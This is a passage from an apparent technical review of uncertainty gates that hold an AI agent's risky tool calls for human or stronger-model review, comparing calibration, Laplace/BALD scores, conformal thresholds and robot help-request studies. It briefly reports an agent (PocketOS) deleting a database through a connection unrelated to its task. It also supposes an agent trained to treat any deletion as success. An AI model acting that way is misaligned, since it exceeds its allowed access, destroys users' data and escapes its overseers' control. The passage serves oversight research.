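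The error rate exceeded the 10% limit in about a tenth of the trials, although the method was meant to keep such trials to 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small number of held-out questions, but the bound already accounts for sample size. A more likely cause is that the method tries 100 thresholds, so an unsafe one may pass by chance. The finite test set also adds noise, which can push the measured rate over the limit when the true rate is just below it. *Reliable LLM-Based Edge-Cloud-Expert Cascades for Telecom Knowledge Systems* (2025) uses Learn-then-Test, which corrects for trying many thresholds. One version tests thresholds in an order fixed in advance, starting with a strict one that still allows enough answers and loosening it until the first failure.

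The guarantee also assumes that held-out and future cases are exchangeable, as if someone had shuffled them together before setting some aside. Suppose 80% of allowed commands are familiar, with an error rate of 5%, and 20% are unfamiliar, with an error rate of 25%. The overall error rate is 9%. If the agent's work changes so that half are unfamiliar, the overall rate rises to 15%, even though neither group's error rate has changed. When Salem and colleagues altered the mix of easy and hard questions, a single threshold failed to meet the limit in up to 47% of trials. The limit applies only to single answers, so an agent that takes many steps can still fail far more than 10% of its tasks.

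### A small model as the gate for a large one

Bergna and colleagues also tested a Laplace gate on their language models. The small model, of width 128, supplied the BALD score and the large one, of width 2,048, produced the answers, so only the small model needed a posterior. The ten classification tasks included sorting news by topic.

The researchers mixed in foreign prompts from two other datasets. For the news classifier, they used film-review sentences and short factual questions. The classifier has no correct label for a film review, so abstaining counted as the right response. The researchers chose λ and the threshold using one foreign dataset, tested the gate on the other, then swapped the two and averaged the results.

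| Source of the BALD score | Foreign prompts rejected | Familiar prompts answered | Accuracy on answered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, σTransfer | 87.6% | 95.9% | 62.1% |
| Small model, conventional | 85.5% | 96.3% | 61.6% |
| Large model, σTransfer | 98.0% | 97.8% | 69.4% |
| Large model, conventional | 97.2% | 97.5% | 69.3% |

The small model was a usable substitute for the large model's posterior, but it missed about six times as many foreign prompts. The rescaled prior in σTransfer made little difference. It raised the rejection rate for foreign prompts on seven of the ten tasks, but the average gain was only 2 percentage points, and the researchers trained one model of each kind at each width.

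The BALD score mattered much more. With one minus the highest averaged probability in its place, the small model rejected only 41% to 42% of foreign prompts and about half of the familiar ones. Rejecting half of all prompts at random would have done at least as well. The large model rejected 84% to 85% of foreign prompts with the same replacement score. These results are good evidence that an epistemic score can find inputs that a probability score misses.

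The test was fairly easy, though, because the foreign prompts came from different tasks, and the researchers excluded pairs in which both datasets concerned sentiment. An agent's hardest unfamiliar cases may look almost the same as routine ones. For example, an agent might send a familiar deletion command to a provider with different backup rules. The models were also small, with only eight layers.

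The threshold maximised the share of familiar prompts answered plus the share of foreign prompts rejected. That sum doesn't account for how common each kind of prompt is or how serious each kind of mistake is. If 100 of 10,000 prompts were foreign, the small model's gate would stop about 88 of them along with 406 familiar ones, so about four in five prompts referred to a human would be familiar. A company should instead set the threshold using its expected traffic and how serious each kind of mistake would be for it. It also can't reuse the threshold on a model of another size, because the scale of BALD scores changes with model width.

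The accuracy column also needs careful reading because it counts every answered foreign prompt as an error. Accuracy was 43.1% on one set of film reviews with two possible labels, which is worse than guessing. The set had 872 familiar reviews, but one of the foreign datasets tested with it had 7,600 news items, so answering a tenth of those items would add 760 errors.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

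Bergna and colleagues' experiment measures how well a gate detects unfamiliar inputs. A gate for an agent also has to detect wrong answers, and it can do the first well and the second badly. When the task was to name the emotion in a message, the small model's gate rejected 99.8% of unfamiliar prompts and let the model answer 99.9% of familiar ones, yet only 47.9% of the answers were right, and nearly all the errors were on familiar prompts.

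Across the ten tasks, gating lowered the large model's average negative log-likelihood on familiar prompts by only 0.005. The gate rejected about 4% of those prompts, so the rejected ones must have had a loss only about 0.12 above the average for familiar prompts. This again shows that the gate was barely selecting the familiar prompts on which the model did poorly.

An agent can also be right about something unfamiliar. If a new cloud service uses the same commands as an old one, the agent may handle it correctly, and stopping the agent would waste an engineer's time. Stopping these commands would count in the gate's favour in an AUROC for familiar against unfamiliar inputs, but against it in an AUROC for right against wrong answers. An evaluator should report both, and measure the second separately on familiar and unfamiliar cases.

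The result also depends on how unfamiliar the test cases are. *Identity Curvature Laplace Approximation for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhdanov, Dereka and Kolesnikov, 2023) distinguishes "near" images, which resemble the training categories, from "far" images, which come from completely different ones. The table gives the AUROC for detecting each kind.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
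|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.833 | 0.901 |
| Last-layer Laplace with GGN | 0.889 | 0.915 | 0.818 | 0.894 |
| Last-layer Laplace with identity matrix | 0.900 | 0.925 | 0.819 | 0.895 |

Near images were harder to detect with every score, especially on ImageNet-200. Laplace did better than the plain probability on CIFAR-10 but worse on ImageNet-200, so BALD's large advantage in Bergna and colleagues' experiment may not hold on other tasks.

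### What calibration can hide

A calibrated score can still lead to the wrong decisions. Suppose a model gives each of 100 commands an 85% probability of being right, and 85 of them are right. Of these 100 commands, 75 go to a familiar service, where the model is right 95% of the time, and 25 go to an unfamiliar one, where it is right 55% of the time. With the threshold of 0.80 from the earlier example, the agent runs all 100, including the 25 for the unfamiliar service.

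| Policy | Expected cost of 100 commands |
|---|---|
| Run everything | 1,500 |
| Refer everything | 2,000 |
| Refer only commands to the unfamiliar service | 875 |

Recalibrating the score cannot find the best policy, because all 100 commands have the same score and would get the same new one. *Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) calls this problem grouping loss. With the Brier score, grouping loss is the average variance of the true probability among cases with the same score. Here it is 0.75 × 0.10² + 0.25 × 0.30² = 0.03, while the calibration error is zero.

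*Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) found this kind of problem in language models, whose confidence can be biased for certain groups, such as people of particular nationalities. Calibration methods that target average performance overlook these differences. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* derives bounds that show when recalibration would remove most of the resulting drop in decision quality, and when most of the drop comes from grouping loss.

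*Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models* (Melo, Varoquaux and Le Morvan, 2026) estimates grouping loss from a model's answers and the true outcomes. It reports substantial grouping loss in language models that answered questions with inherent randomness, though less in larger and instruction-tuned models. The method also identifies subgroups where a model is consistently overconfident or underconfident. Using it to decide which cases to pass to a stronger model gave higher accuracy at lower cost than competing approaches.

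Melo and colleagues count grouping loss as epistemic uncertainty, but they measure it from outcomes, while a BALD score comes from the model's weights. The two measures can complement each other. If the logit variance is higher for the unfamiliar service, a gate that uses both the probability and the variance could separate the two groups of commands. If the model saw many misleading training examples for a service and is wrong about it, the variance would be low, and only outcomes would reveal the error.

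A search for bad subgroups can turn up groups that look bad only by chance. Suppose the model is right 85% of the time everywhere, and an engineer divides the held-out commands into groups of 20. Chance would typically move a group's accuracy by 8 points, so the worst of many groups would look much worse than 85%. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) recommends keeping the labels used to correct a score separate from the labels used to audit it. The engineer can do the same here, looking for suspicious groups in one set of labeled commands and checking them in another.

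Separate thresholds for each group can also reduce the number of questions answered and require more test data. Salem and colleagues divided questions by difficulty and limited the error rate in every group at once. This eliminated violations of the limit in 500 trials with Qwen3-4B, but the share of questions the model answered fell from 84.9% to 47.8%. With five groups, their correction for multiple tests raises the minimum number of error-free answers needed to support a 10% limit from 29 to 44 per group. A company should therefore define only a few groups, based on the consequences of errors.

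### Shift after deployment

A threshold can become outdated when the model, its users or the services it controls change. Yu and colleagues tested their Columbia River model at ten other river stations, where its error rate ranged from 34% to 83%. Chow's rule sent only 8% to 36% of days to review because the model's confidence stayed high.

Another gate measured how far each day's data lay from the training data, and it flagged every day at every station. Assuming that reviewers never made mistakes and had unlimited time, reviewing every day gave the lowest loss at eight of the ten stations. With a fixed number of reviews, though, the learned risk scores did little to identify which days to check. When a reviewer with 95% accuracy checked half the days, the loss per day was 1.773 with the six-signal estimator and 1.778 with Chow's rule, compared with 1.865 without any review. An alarm can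 therefore show that a gate no longer applies without showing which cases are wrong. The company then needs labelled data from the new setting.

*Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* (Pearson, Alves and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing the deferral policy when epistemic uncertainty is high, because a learned deferral rule may fail on unfamiliar cases. Both of its methods for doing this detect fraud better than leading alternatives.

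In Pearson (2024), an earlier thesis with the same main title, the system estimates how densely the training data cover the area around each bank-account application. An application in a sparse area goes to the human reviewer with the best average record, and the learned rule assigns the rest. To test this, Pearson added noise to 20% of the applications and sent 40% of all applications to simulated reviewers. The table shows the weighted error total per 100 applications, counting a missed fraud as 1 and a wrongly rejected customer as 0.056.

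| Policy | Noise in numerical data only | High noise in all data |
|---|---|---|
| Switch between policies | 5.06 | 4.83 |
| Learned rule with probabilities adjusted for density | 4.93 | 5.48 |
| Learned rule only | 5.07 | 5.89 |
| Defer unfamiliar applications only | 5.36 | 5.75 |
| Defer at random | 5.25 | 6.08 |

Switching helped greatly under high noise but hardly at all when only numerical data changed. The method used density instead of curvature, and artificial noise may be easier to detect than a new kind of fraud. A BALD score or logit variance could serve the same purpose in an agent, but this experiment doesn't show how well either would work.

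The gate also changes the data a company collects. Engineers see the commands it stops but may miss mistakes among those it allows. *conformal prediction and people* (2024) points out that people's use of predictions can change the distribution of cases, and that the true answers often arrive too late for recalibration. A company can reduce the problem by sending a small random sample of allowed commands to a reviewer. If a sample of 299 contains no errors, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate among allowed commands was below 1% during the period sampled.

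### Tests to ask for

Someone reviewing a proposed gate should ask for the following results, all at a threshold fixed before the final test:

1. **Random deferral at the same rate.** If the model errs 20% of the time and people err 5% of the time, sending them a random 30% of cases lowers the error rate to 15.5%. Only an improvement beyond that is evidence for the score. In Pearson's test with numerical noise, deferring unfamiliar applications did worse than deferring at random.
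2. **A plain probability score with the same calibration data.** Yu and colleagues gave a recalibrated confidence score the same data as their six-signal estimator. Across 12 models, the estimator was cheaper on seven, but its average cost was slightly higher. Most of its advantage over raw confidence had come from recalibration.
3. **The same gate without curvature.** Zhdanov and colleagues' identity matrix matched or beat the curvature-based versions in five of six tests.
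4. **Error detection on familiar cases.** A high AUROC for foreign inputs can't substitute for this, as the emotion task shows. The test should also include unfamiliar cases that closely resemble routine work.
5. **Error rates for important subgroups.** The report should give the number of cases in each group, since a group with ten commands and no errors could easily have a true error rate of 20%.
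6. **Results with realistic reviewers.** Yu and colleagues' model was 92.7% accurate alone. Adding a reviewer with 95% accuracy raised this to 93.6%, but a reviewer with 90% accuracy lowered it to 91.3%. Better standard scores may also make no difference to the combined system. In *Assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, the supplement to the ovarian-tumour study, two methods had calibration errors of 0.047 and 0.065 but almost identical joint scores of 0.394 and 0.393.
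7. **Total cost and its uncertainty.** The comparison should include running everything and referring everything. Repeating it on different tasks or time periods would show whether a small saving is more than chance.

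## Running the gate inside a multi-step agent

A gate that works well on single answers can fail over a whole task, because every step is another chance for a false alarm. The small-model gate of Bergna and colleagues stopped about 4% of familiar prompts. At that rate, if the steps are independent, an agent has a 0.96⁵⁰, or 13%, chance of completing 50 familiar steps without interruption. The gate would therefore interrupt 87% of such tasks, even though nothing unfamiliar happens in them.

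### False alarms over a whole task

To interrupt only 10% of these tasks, the gate could stop no more than 0.21% of familiar steps, or about one in 475.

A 4% false-alarm rate over 50 steps averages two false alarms per task, whether or not the steps are correlated. But if correlation makes the alarms cluster in a few tasks, more tasks will have none.

| How the false alarms fall | Tasks interrupted | Alarms per interrupted task |
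|---|---|---|
| On 4% of steps in every task, independently | 87% | 2.3 |
| On 31% of steps in a tenth of tasks and 1% in the rest | 46% | 4.4 |
| On every step in 4% of tasks and none in the rest | 4% | 50 |

Steps in the same task share a history and often use the same service, so interruptions are likely to cluster somewhat. A company has to run whole tasks and count the interruptions to find out how much they cluster, because it can't tell from single prompts.

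Even a gate that catches most errors may not be worth running on every step. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps and the gate catches 80% of those mistakes. With a perfect reviewer, the share of 50-step tasks completed without a mistake would rise from 61% to 90%. But if a mistake costs 100 and a review costs 15, as before, and the reviewer errs 5% of the time, the gate would refer about 2.4 steps per task. The reviews and the reviewer's errors would together cost 48, more than the 40 that the caught mistakes would have cost.

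If the gate checks only each task's two irreversible steps, where a mistake costs 1,000, false alarms would interrupt 8% of tasks. Referrals would cost about 6 per task, including the reviewer's own mistakes, and the gate would catch mistakes that would have cost 16 per task. Choosing which steps to check can therefore matter more than improving the score.

### Why calibrated steps do not make a calibrated task

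Multiplying an agent's confidence at each step can give the wrong chance of success for the whole task, even if the agent is perfectly calibrated on each step. Lin and colleagues give a simple example in which an agent takes two steps whose success depends on the same coin toss. The agent reports 50% confidence in each step, which is perfectly calibrated because each succeeds half the time, and the product is 25%. But the task succeeds 50% of the time if both steps need heads, and never if one needs heads and the other needs tails.

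For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ, the probability that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

With two 90% steps and a correlation of 0.5, this is 85.5%, compared with a product of 81%.

In a longer task, each step's success can be correlated with whether every earlier step succeeded. Let R be the probability that they all did. A step that succeeds with probability p overall then succeeds after a clean record with probability

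p + ρ√(p(1 − p))√((1 − R)/R)

If p is 95% and ρ is 0.1, this is 95.7% when R is 90% and 98.3% when R is 30%, so the same weak correlation distorts the product more as failures accumulate.

These formulas assume that one failed step makes the whole task fail, which isn't true of agents that can retry. The counterexample also depends on what counts as a successful step. Its second case would not arise if a step counted as failed whenever it made later success impossible. But while the agent is running, nobody can observe whether a step has done that, and estimating it is the same problem we started with.

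Overconfidence has the opposite effect, making the product too high. If each of 20 independent steps succeeds 97% of the time but the agent reports 99%, the product is 82% while the true success rate is 54%. Lin and colleagues found both effects. On short chains of questions, overconfidence dominated and the product was too high. On ALFWorld, the household simulation, multiplying the steps' actual success rates gave an estimate that was too low beyond the first few steps, as expected when step outcomes are positively correlated. Evidence of correlation appeared in both models tested on ALFWorld, but in only one of four conditions on the question chains.

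Trajectory calibration compares an estimate directly with the task's outcome, so it avoids multiplication. An estimator is calibrated in this sense if, at every checkpoint, 70% of the running tasks it gives a 70% chance of success go on to succeed, and likewise for other percentages. Each checkpoint has to be checked separately because pooling can hide errors. Suppose an agent reports 60% confidence in 100 tasks at step 10, of which 70 succeed, and in 50 tasks at step 40, of which 20 succeed. Together, 90 of the 150 tasks succeed, which is exactly 60%, but the agent is seriously overconfident at step 40, where only 40% succeed.

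Lin and colleagues measured this on four models with tasks of up to 50 steps and found that pooling hid late overconfidence. The agents' stated confidence also did not consistently outperform a baseline that used only the step number. The step number is probably informative because easy tasks finish early, so many of the tasks still running at step 40 are going badly. A curvature score that rises as the history grows might reflect little more than the step number, so an evaluator should check whether it still separates successes from failures among tasks at the same step. This check takes a lot of data, because if 5% of the tasks still on track go wrong at each step, only about 129 of 1,000 are still on track after 40 steps.

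Tools add uncertainty from outside the model. If a tool returns yesterday's list of storage volumes, every plausible setting of the weights may lead the agent to delete the same wrong volume, so the BALD score will be low. Lin and colleagues cite a study of safety-critical systems in which stale data, unclear handovers to people and coordination delays contributed more to several failures than model error did.

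### Deferring single actions to a stronger model

*ReDAct* tested where in a step to measure uncertainty. Its agent writes out its reasoning, then selects an action in a separate call to the model. The researchers ran Qwen3-80B on 100 ALFWorld tasks, and GPT-5.2 labelled 1,555 of the steps as right and the other 856 as wrong. The table gives the AUROC for detecting the wrong steps.

| Score | Computed on the action | Computed on the reasoning |
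|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 0.710 | 0.596 |
| Negative log-probability of the whole text | 0.704 | 0.682 |
| The same, divided by length (perplexity) | 0.684 | 0.616 |

The scores worked better when measured on the action, although the advantage was small for the probability of the whole text. Semantic entropy, which requires several sampled actions, reached only 0.665. The labels mostly penalised wasted effort, such as searching the same cabinet twice, so these figures don't show how well the scores would detect a dangerous command.

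The researchers then deferred uncertain actions to a larger model. They set the threshold to average five deferrals per task on the 100 calibration tasks. On 400 new tasks, the system averaged 3.6 deferrals per task when it used perplexity to measure uncertainty. This may be partly because each action by the larger model changes the situations the small model encounters later.

| Who decides | Success on ALFWorld | Success on MiniGrid |
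|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B alone | 68.3% | 85.5% |
| Qwen3-80B, with random deferral to GPT-5.2 | 77.0% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-80B, with deferral by perplexity to GPT-5.2 | 80.8% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 78.3% | 99.0% |

On ALFWorld, deferral by perplexity matched GPT-5.2 with about 15% as many calls to it, for $16 instead of $45. On MiniGrid, a set of small grid mazes, deferral by perplexity fell short of GPT-5.2. Random deferral at a similar rate achieved about 70% of the gain on ALFWorld and 79% on MiniGrid, so most of the benefit came from using a better model occasionally, not from choosing when to use it.

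If a person replaced GPT-5.2 at 15 per review, 3.6 referrals would cost 54 per task. If a failed task costs 100, even a person who made every task succeed would save only about 32. Timing would also be a problem, because most deferrals on ALFWorld came late in the task. The researchers suggest that the small model's uncertainty rose as it went further down a bad path. A late referral may still help when the agent is searching for a lost mug, but not when it has already deleted something that can't be recovered.

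### Waiting for evidence without waiting too long

An agent that is unsure now may be surer after another step. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* treats escalation as an optimal-stopping problem, in which the decision to stop depends on what further evidence could reveal. While a small model writes an answer, the system keeps updating b, its estimate of the probability that the finished answer will be right. At each step, the small model can continue or hand over to a stronger model, which is right with probability q. The penalties are κ for each step, γ for an escalation, and L for a wrong answer.

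A simple rule compares escalating now with finishing the answer alone. At step t of T, it escalates if

b < q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L

At the last step, the threshold reduces to q − γ/L, which is the earlier cost rule with a stronger model in place of the person. In the paper's simulation, q is 0.9, γ is 0.15, L is 1, κ is 0.002 and T is 40, so the threshold starts at 0.828 and falls to 0.75 by the last step. The small model is right only 60% of the time on average, so the rule escalates 62% of questions at the first step.

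The optimal policy also accounts for the value of the next piece of evidence. A program works backwards from the last step. At each level of b, it compares the penalty for escalating with the penalty for one more step plus the expected penalty from there. The thresholds stay between 0.02 and 0.08 until the end, then jump to 0.75. This policy escalated 40% of questions instead of 68%, with 96.0% accuracy instead of 93.4%.

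The same reasoning applies to a command. Suppose the agent has a 70% chance of being right. With the earlier costs, running the command has an expected cost of 30, and referring it costs 20. A read-only check costs 1 and is equally likely to raise the chance to 95% or lower it to 45%. The agent would run the command after a good result, at an expected cost of 5, and refer it after a bad one, at a cost of 20. Checking first lowers the expected total from 20 to 13.5.

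This works only because a read-only check leaves every option open, as writing more text does in the simulation. Once an agent has run an irreversible command, escalation can no longer prevent the loss. A company could therefore treat each irreversible call as the last step of a separate stopping problem. The agent could read and investigate with little interference, and the full threshold would apply just before the call.

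The paper also proves a limit on the harm from errors in estimating b. At the simple rule's threshold, where finishing alone and escalating have the same expected loss, the average extra loss per decision is at most L times the average error in b. If a mistake has a loss of 100 and the average error is 5 percentage points, the limit is 5. The danger is a model that is confidently wrong. When the simulation made 30% of the wrong answers look like right ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the system escalated less often because those cases looked safe.

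In the paper's smaller test on real models, Qwen2.5-Coder attempted 257 programming problems in versions with 1.5 and 7 billion weights. The small version solved 62.3% and the large one 80.9%. An estimate based on running averages of token uncertainty had an AUROC that rose from 0.51 at the start of an answer to 0.76 at the end, so early warnings were less reliable. Escalating to the large model whenever the estimate fell below 0.5 raised accuracy to 74.7% and generated about as many tokens as the small model alone, because the system abandoned many bad answers early. Waiting for complete answers before choosing which to escalate reached 75% but used 41% more tokens than the small model alone. This test used a fixed threshold instead of the optimal schedule, and neither model called any tools.

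### Robots that ask people for help

Robotics researchers have studied requests for human help more directly. In KnowNo (Ren et al., 2023), a language model chooses between possible plans for a robot. KnowNo uses conformal prediction to keep every plan that is plausible enough, and the robot asks a person if more than one remains. The method assumes the robot can carry out whichever plan the person picks.

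Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) dropped that assumption in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*. Their system samples ten possible movements, predicts the result of each, and describes the results in words. A vision-language model then assigns probabilities to the descriptions and to "none of the above", based on how well each fits the instruction. If only one movement passes the cutoff, the robot acts. If several options pass, it asks the user what they meant. If only "none of the above" passes, it asks a person to guide its arm and later learns from the correction.

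The researchers set the cutoff for whole tasks. They took 80 calibration tasks, each with two or three decisions, and for each task recorded the lowest probability that the model gave to any correct option. For a target of 85%, their formula requires 69 of the 80 tasks to meet the cutoff. Setting the cutoff this way accounts for correlation between decisions without modeling it. If 50 decisions each had a separate guarantee that allowed a 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error could be as high as 50%. The calibration tasks continued with the correct action after every decision, though, so the guarantee may not hold once the robot has made a mistake.

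The next table gives the average share of a task's steps in which a person intervened, counting a question to the user as one step.

| What triggered the request | Putting a cup in a bin | Inserting a block | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues' method | 6% | 5% | 5.8% |
| A person watching the robot | 10% | 6% | 20% |
| Disagreement within an ensemble | 16% | 26% | 27% |

The ensemble needed about three to five times as much help as the new method. The ensemble responds to differences between movements, even when all of them would succeed. A curvature score on the text of a command could have the same problem, because different plausible sets of weights may favour different but equally safe ways of writing the command. This is another reason to score a judgement about the command's effect.

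In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) trained a small classifier to decide when a robot needed help, based on the uncertainty of each token that encodes the robot's movements. One version learned from experts' labels for every step, and another learned only from whether each run succeeded. They compared the classifier with a fixed threshold on entropy.

| Alarm | Average step of first alarm in failed runs | Steps flagged in failed runs | Steps flagged in successful runs |
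|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on step labels | 5.6 | 47.2% | 4.7% |
| Classifier trained on outcomes | 7.9 | 10.5% | 0.8% |
| Entropy threshold | 6.9 | 11.8% | 3.1% |

The classifier that raised the earliest alarms also interrupted most often. It raised an alarm on 4.7% of steps in successful runs, or about 0.7 times per run, since these runs lasted only about 15 steps. At the same rate, a 50-step task would have more than two alarms. On familiar tasks, the classifier labelled 88.7% of steps correctly, compared with 48.4% for an entropy threshold calibrated on the same kind of labels, so the pattern of uncertainty across tokens contained information that a single number lost. One of its inputs is called "epistemic uncertainty", but it is computed from the logits of a single set of weights. The study measured when the alarms came but did not test whether help at that point would have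 saved the task.

Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) varied the model's weights in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*. Their robots generate a movement by adjusting random noise in small steps. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on the same data in different random orders, and used the difference between the copies' adjustments as the uncertainty score. They set the alarm threshold using only successful runs.

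Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raise no alarm, so guessing scores 50%. The two-copy version averaged 72% across two simulated benchmarks and a real robot, 8 points more than the best alternative. It still raised an alarm in about a fifth of successful runs. The researchers also timed the calculation on the real robot.

| Version | Balanced accuracy | Added time per decision |
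|---|---|---|
| Four copies | 78% | 251 ms |
| Two copies | 73% | 89 ms |
| Two copies, with the fewest calculations | 70% | 32 ms |
| One copy, compared with itself after adding noise to its weights | 68% | 29 ms |

The last version is similar to replacing the curvature with an identity matrix, and it lost only 2 points against the comparable ensemble.

A robot can also use its uncertainty to choose what kind of help to request. *REALM* (Hagenow and Shah, 2025) estimates how much uncertainty about the robot's movement would remain after each kind of human input, and favours inputs that demand less of the person. If the predicted movements form two distinct groups, the person may only need to choose between them, but if they spread out in all directions, the person may have to take control. An agent unsure which of two storage volumes to use could likewise ask an engineer to pick one rather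 than write a whole new command.

### Scoring a tool call with curvature

None of these agents and robots used a Laplace or Fisher score to trigger a request for help. Lin and colleagues list ten ways to estimate the reliability of a whole task, none of them a Laplace or Fisher method. The closest method in Römer and colleagues' robot experiments estimates posterior uncertainty from last-layer gradients, but they used it only to choose which demonstrations to collect. For two of their models, this method raised the average success rate over the course of training by 1.0 and 1.4 points compared with random choice, while disagreement between copies raised the rate by 7.7 and 6.9 points. A curvature gate for tool calls is therefore an extrapolation, mostly from results on single answers.

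The gate should compute the score after the model has written the complete call, including every argument, and before the call runs. Scoring the reasoning would give an earlier result, but *ReDAct* found it less informative, and the call may still change after that point.

As with the gradient score, averaging over tokens can hide a single doubtful one. Suppose a 50-token call gives a probability of 99.9% to 49 tokens and 50% to the one that begins the volume's name. Its average negative log-probability is 0.015. A second call with all 50 tokens at 98% averages 0.020, so the average ranks the second call as more uncertain. The least certain token, however, has a negative log-probability of 0.69 in the first call and 0.02 in the second. A gate based on tokens should therefore focus on those that determine the call's effect, such as the tool's name, the start of an identifier, or an option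 that skips confirmation. For each of these, it would compute the variance of the difference between the logits of the chosen token and its most likely alternative.

A company with labelled commands can instead fine-tune an adapter to judge whole calls, as in the earlier two-command example. The gate would work like this:

1. The software holds the call and checks whether it could cause irreversible changes. If not, it runs the call.
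2. It adds a fixed question, such as whether the call is safe and within the user's request, and the model processes it. The score f is the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no".
3. A backward pass gives J, the gradient of f with respect to the adapter's weights.
4. The software combines J with the stored curvature H to get the logit variance, then corrects the probability for it as in the two-command example.
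5. If that probability reaches the threshold for this kind of action, the software runs the call. Otherwise it keeps holding the call and shows it to a person.

Suppose two deletion calls both have f = 3, a plain probability of 0.953. The earlier variances of 0.024 for the familiar service and 0.91 for the unfamiliar one give corrected probabilities of 0.952 and 0.929. When a mistake costs 1,000, the threshold is 0.935, so the gate runs the call on the familiar service and refers the other to a human, whereas without the curvature it would run both.

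Processing the history takes the most computation, because the adapter affects every position and an exact gradient has to go back through the whole history instead of reusing stored results. The table gives rough figures for a 20,000-token history, a 50-token call and a 20-token question. In these figures, a backward pass takes as much computation as a forward pass, because most of the model's weights are frozen.

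| Method | Extra work per call, in tokens processed |
|---|---|
| Probabilities of the call's own tokens | Almost none |
| Last-layer Laplace on the judgement | 20 |
| Adapter gradient through the call and question only | 140 |
| Adapter gradient through the whole history | About 40,000 |
| Ten sampled adapters, each processing the whole history | About 200,000 |

If each step adds 400 tokens, the agent processes 20,000 tokens in a 50-step task. Computing the full gradient at every step would take about 51 times as much work as the task itself. It would also need 5.2 gigabytes of memory just to store one vector per token at each layer of a model with 32 layers of width 4,096.

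Stopping the gradient at the start of the call reduces computation enough to make the method practical, but it leaves out uncertainty about how the model interpreted the history. The company must then compute H with the same shortened gradients, or the two parts of the variance formula will describe different functions. It could check the shortcut by computing full gradients for a few hundred recorded calls and comparing how the two versions rank them.

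The gate also has to cover every route to an irreversible action. The PocketOS agent deleted the database through a connection unrelated to its task, so a gate covering only the tools meant for that task would have missed the call. If an agent can issue several calls at once, the software has to hold all of them until it has scored the irreversible ones.

### Setting the threshold by task

A company can control false interruptions directly by calibrating on whole tasks. It takes successful tasks that were not used in training and records the highest risk score among the gated calls in each one. The risk score is 1 minus the corrected probability, multiplied by the severity of a mistake if the stakes vary. With 99 such tasks, setting the threshold at the 90th-lowest of these maximums keeps the chance of interrupting a future successful task to at most 10%, if future tasks resemble the recorded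 ones. This holds however the steps within a task are correlated.

The same threshold may miss most failures, so the company also has to test it on failed tasks, counting an alarm only if it came before the irreversible call. If the threshold that limits interruptions is looser than the one from the cost rule, the company has to accept more interruptions, gate fewer kinds of action, or find a better score.

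Recorded tasks also show only what happened without the gate. A person who corrects one step changes every step after it, as the larger model did in *ReDAct*. The company should therefore run a second set of tasks with the gate switched on and adjust the threshold before relying on it.

Researchers could test a curvature trigger in the same way on ALFWorld, using a small model with downloadable weights. With the same number of referrals per task, deferring based on the curvature score would have to save more tasks than deferring at random or based on the step number, token entropy, or a score computed by adding equal noise to every weight.

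## Errors that do not show up as uncertainty about the weights

Even with a well-chosen prior, a gate based on the exact posterior over a model's weights would pass some serious mistakes. The posterior captures disagreement among the weight settings that fit the training data, so it does not reflect mistakes that all those settings share.

### Mistakes that every plausible model shares

False training data can cause such mistakes. Suppose the roughly 380 fine-tuning examples for the familiar service came from people who wrongly believed that it keeps backups after a deletion. The logit variance for a deletion would be 0.024, the same as if the labels were true, because the curvature depends on the number of examples and the model's predictions. More examples from the same people would lower it further. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (Fonseca, Rodrigues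 and Romano, 2026) notes that detectors based on repeated sampling or internal signals also assign low uncertainty to faithfully copied errors by design. Catching these errors takes information from outside the model, such as the provider's current documentation or a trial deletion in a disposable project.

A model can also be too simple to represent the truth. Suppose a migration has two steps, stopping writes and redirecting traffic. A script that does both or neither is safe, but a script that does only one corrupts data. A model that adds a separate weight for each step can't represent this rule. With 400 examples of each of the four combinations, its best fit gives every script a 50% chance of being safe. At λ = 1, its BALD score is about 0.001 bits, so nearly all of its uncertainty counts as aleatoric. A slightly richer model would have almost no uncertainty.

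A gate on the predicted probability would at least refer these scripts to a person. But if the data contained 800 safe scripts and eight harmful ones, evenly divided within each group, the same model would give every script a 99% chance of being safe. Neither gate would then stop the harmful scripts. Comparing predictions with outcomes for each combination would reveal the problem, and a richer model could fix it.

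Sometimes an instruction leaves the user's aim unclear. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, give the example of someone asking when the first Harry Potter film came out, which depends on the country. They cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in a set of Google queries had ambiguities like this. A model that knew every release date would have no epistemic uncertainty, and it might show no uncertainty at all if it always assumed the same country. Asking the user which country they meant would resolve the ambiguity.

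Training can also firmly instil the wrong objective. Suppose a company rewarded an agent for freeing storage, and the agent learned to treat any deleted volume as a success. If every plausible setting of the weights favours deletion, the BALD score will be low. Developers can look for this problem with test tasks in which the reward and the intended result differ. Once the agent is running, protection has to come from controls that don't depend on its own assessment, such as a permission only a person can grant.

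### Confident errors in sharp regions

In *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026) try to detect some confident falsehoods using only the model. They call an error stubborn if the model is confident in it and keeps giving it when sampled repeatedly. They hypothesise that well-supported facts sit in flat regions of the loss because many training contexts back them up, and that stubborn errors sit in sharp regions because the model memorised them from sparse or noisy examples.

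Their method, EPGS, first picks out the key name in the model's answer, such as "Christopher Nolan" when the question is who directed *Inception*. It treats that answer as correct and computes g, the gradient of the loss on the name with respect to the weights of the last transformer block. It then adds Gaussian noise to the question's embeddings, the vectors that represent its words inside the model, and computes a second gradient, g′. The score is

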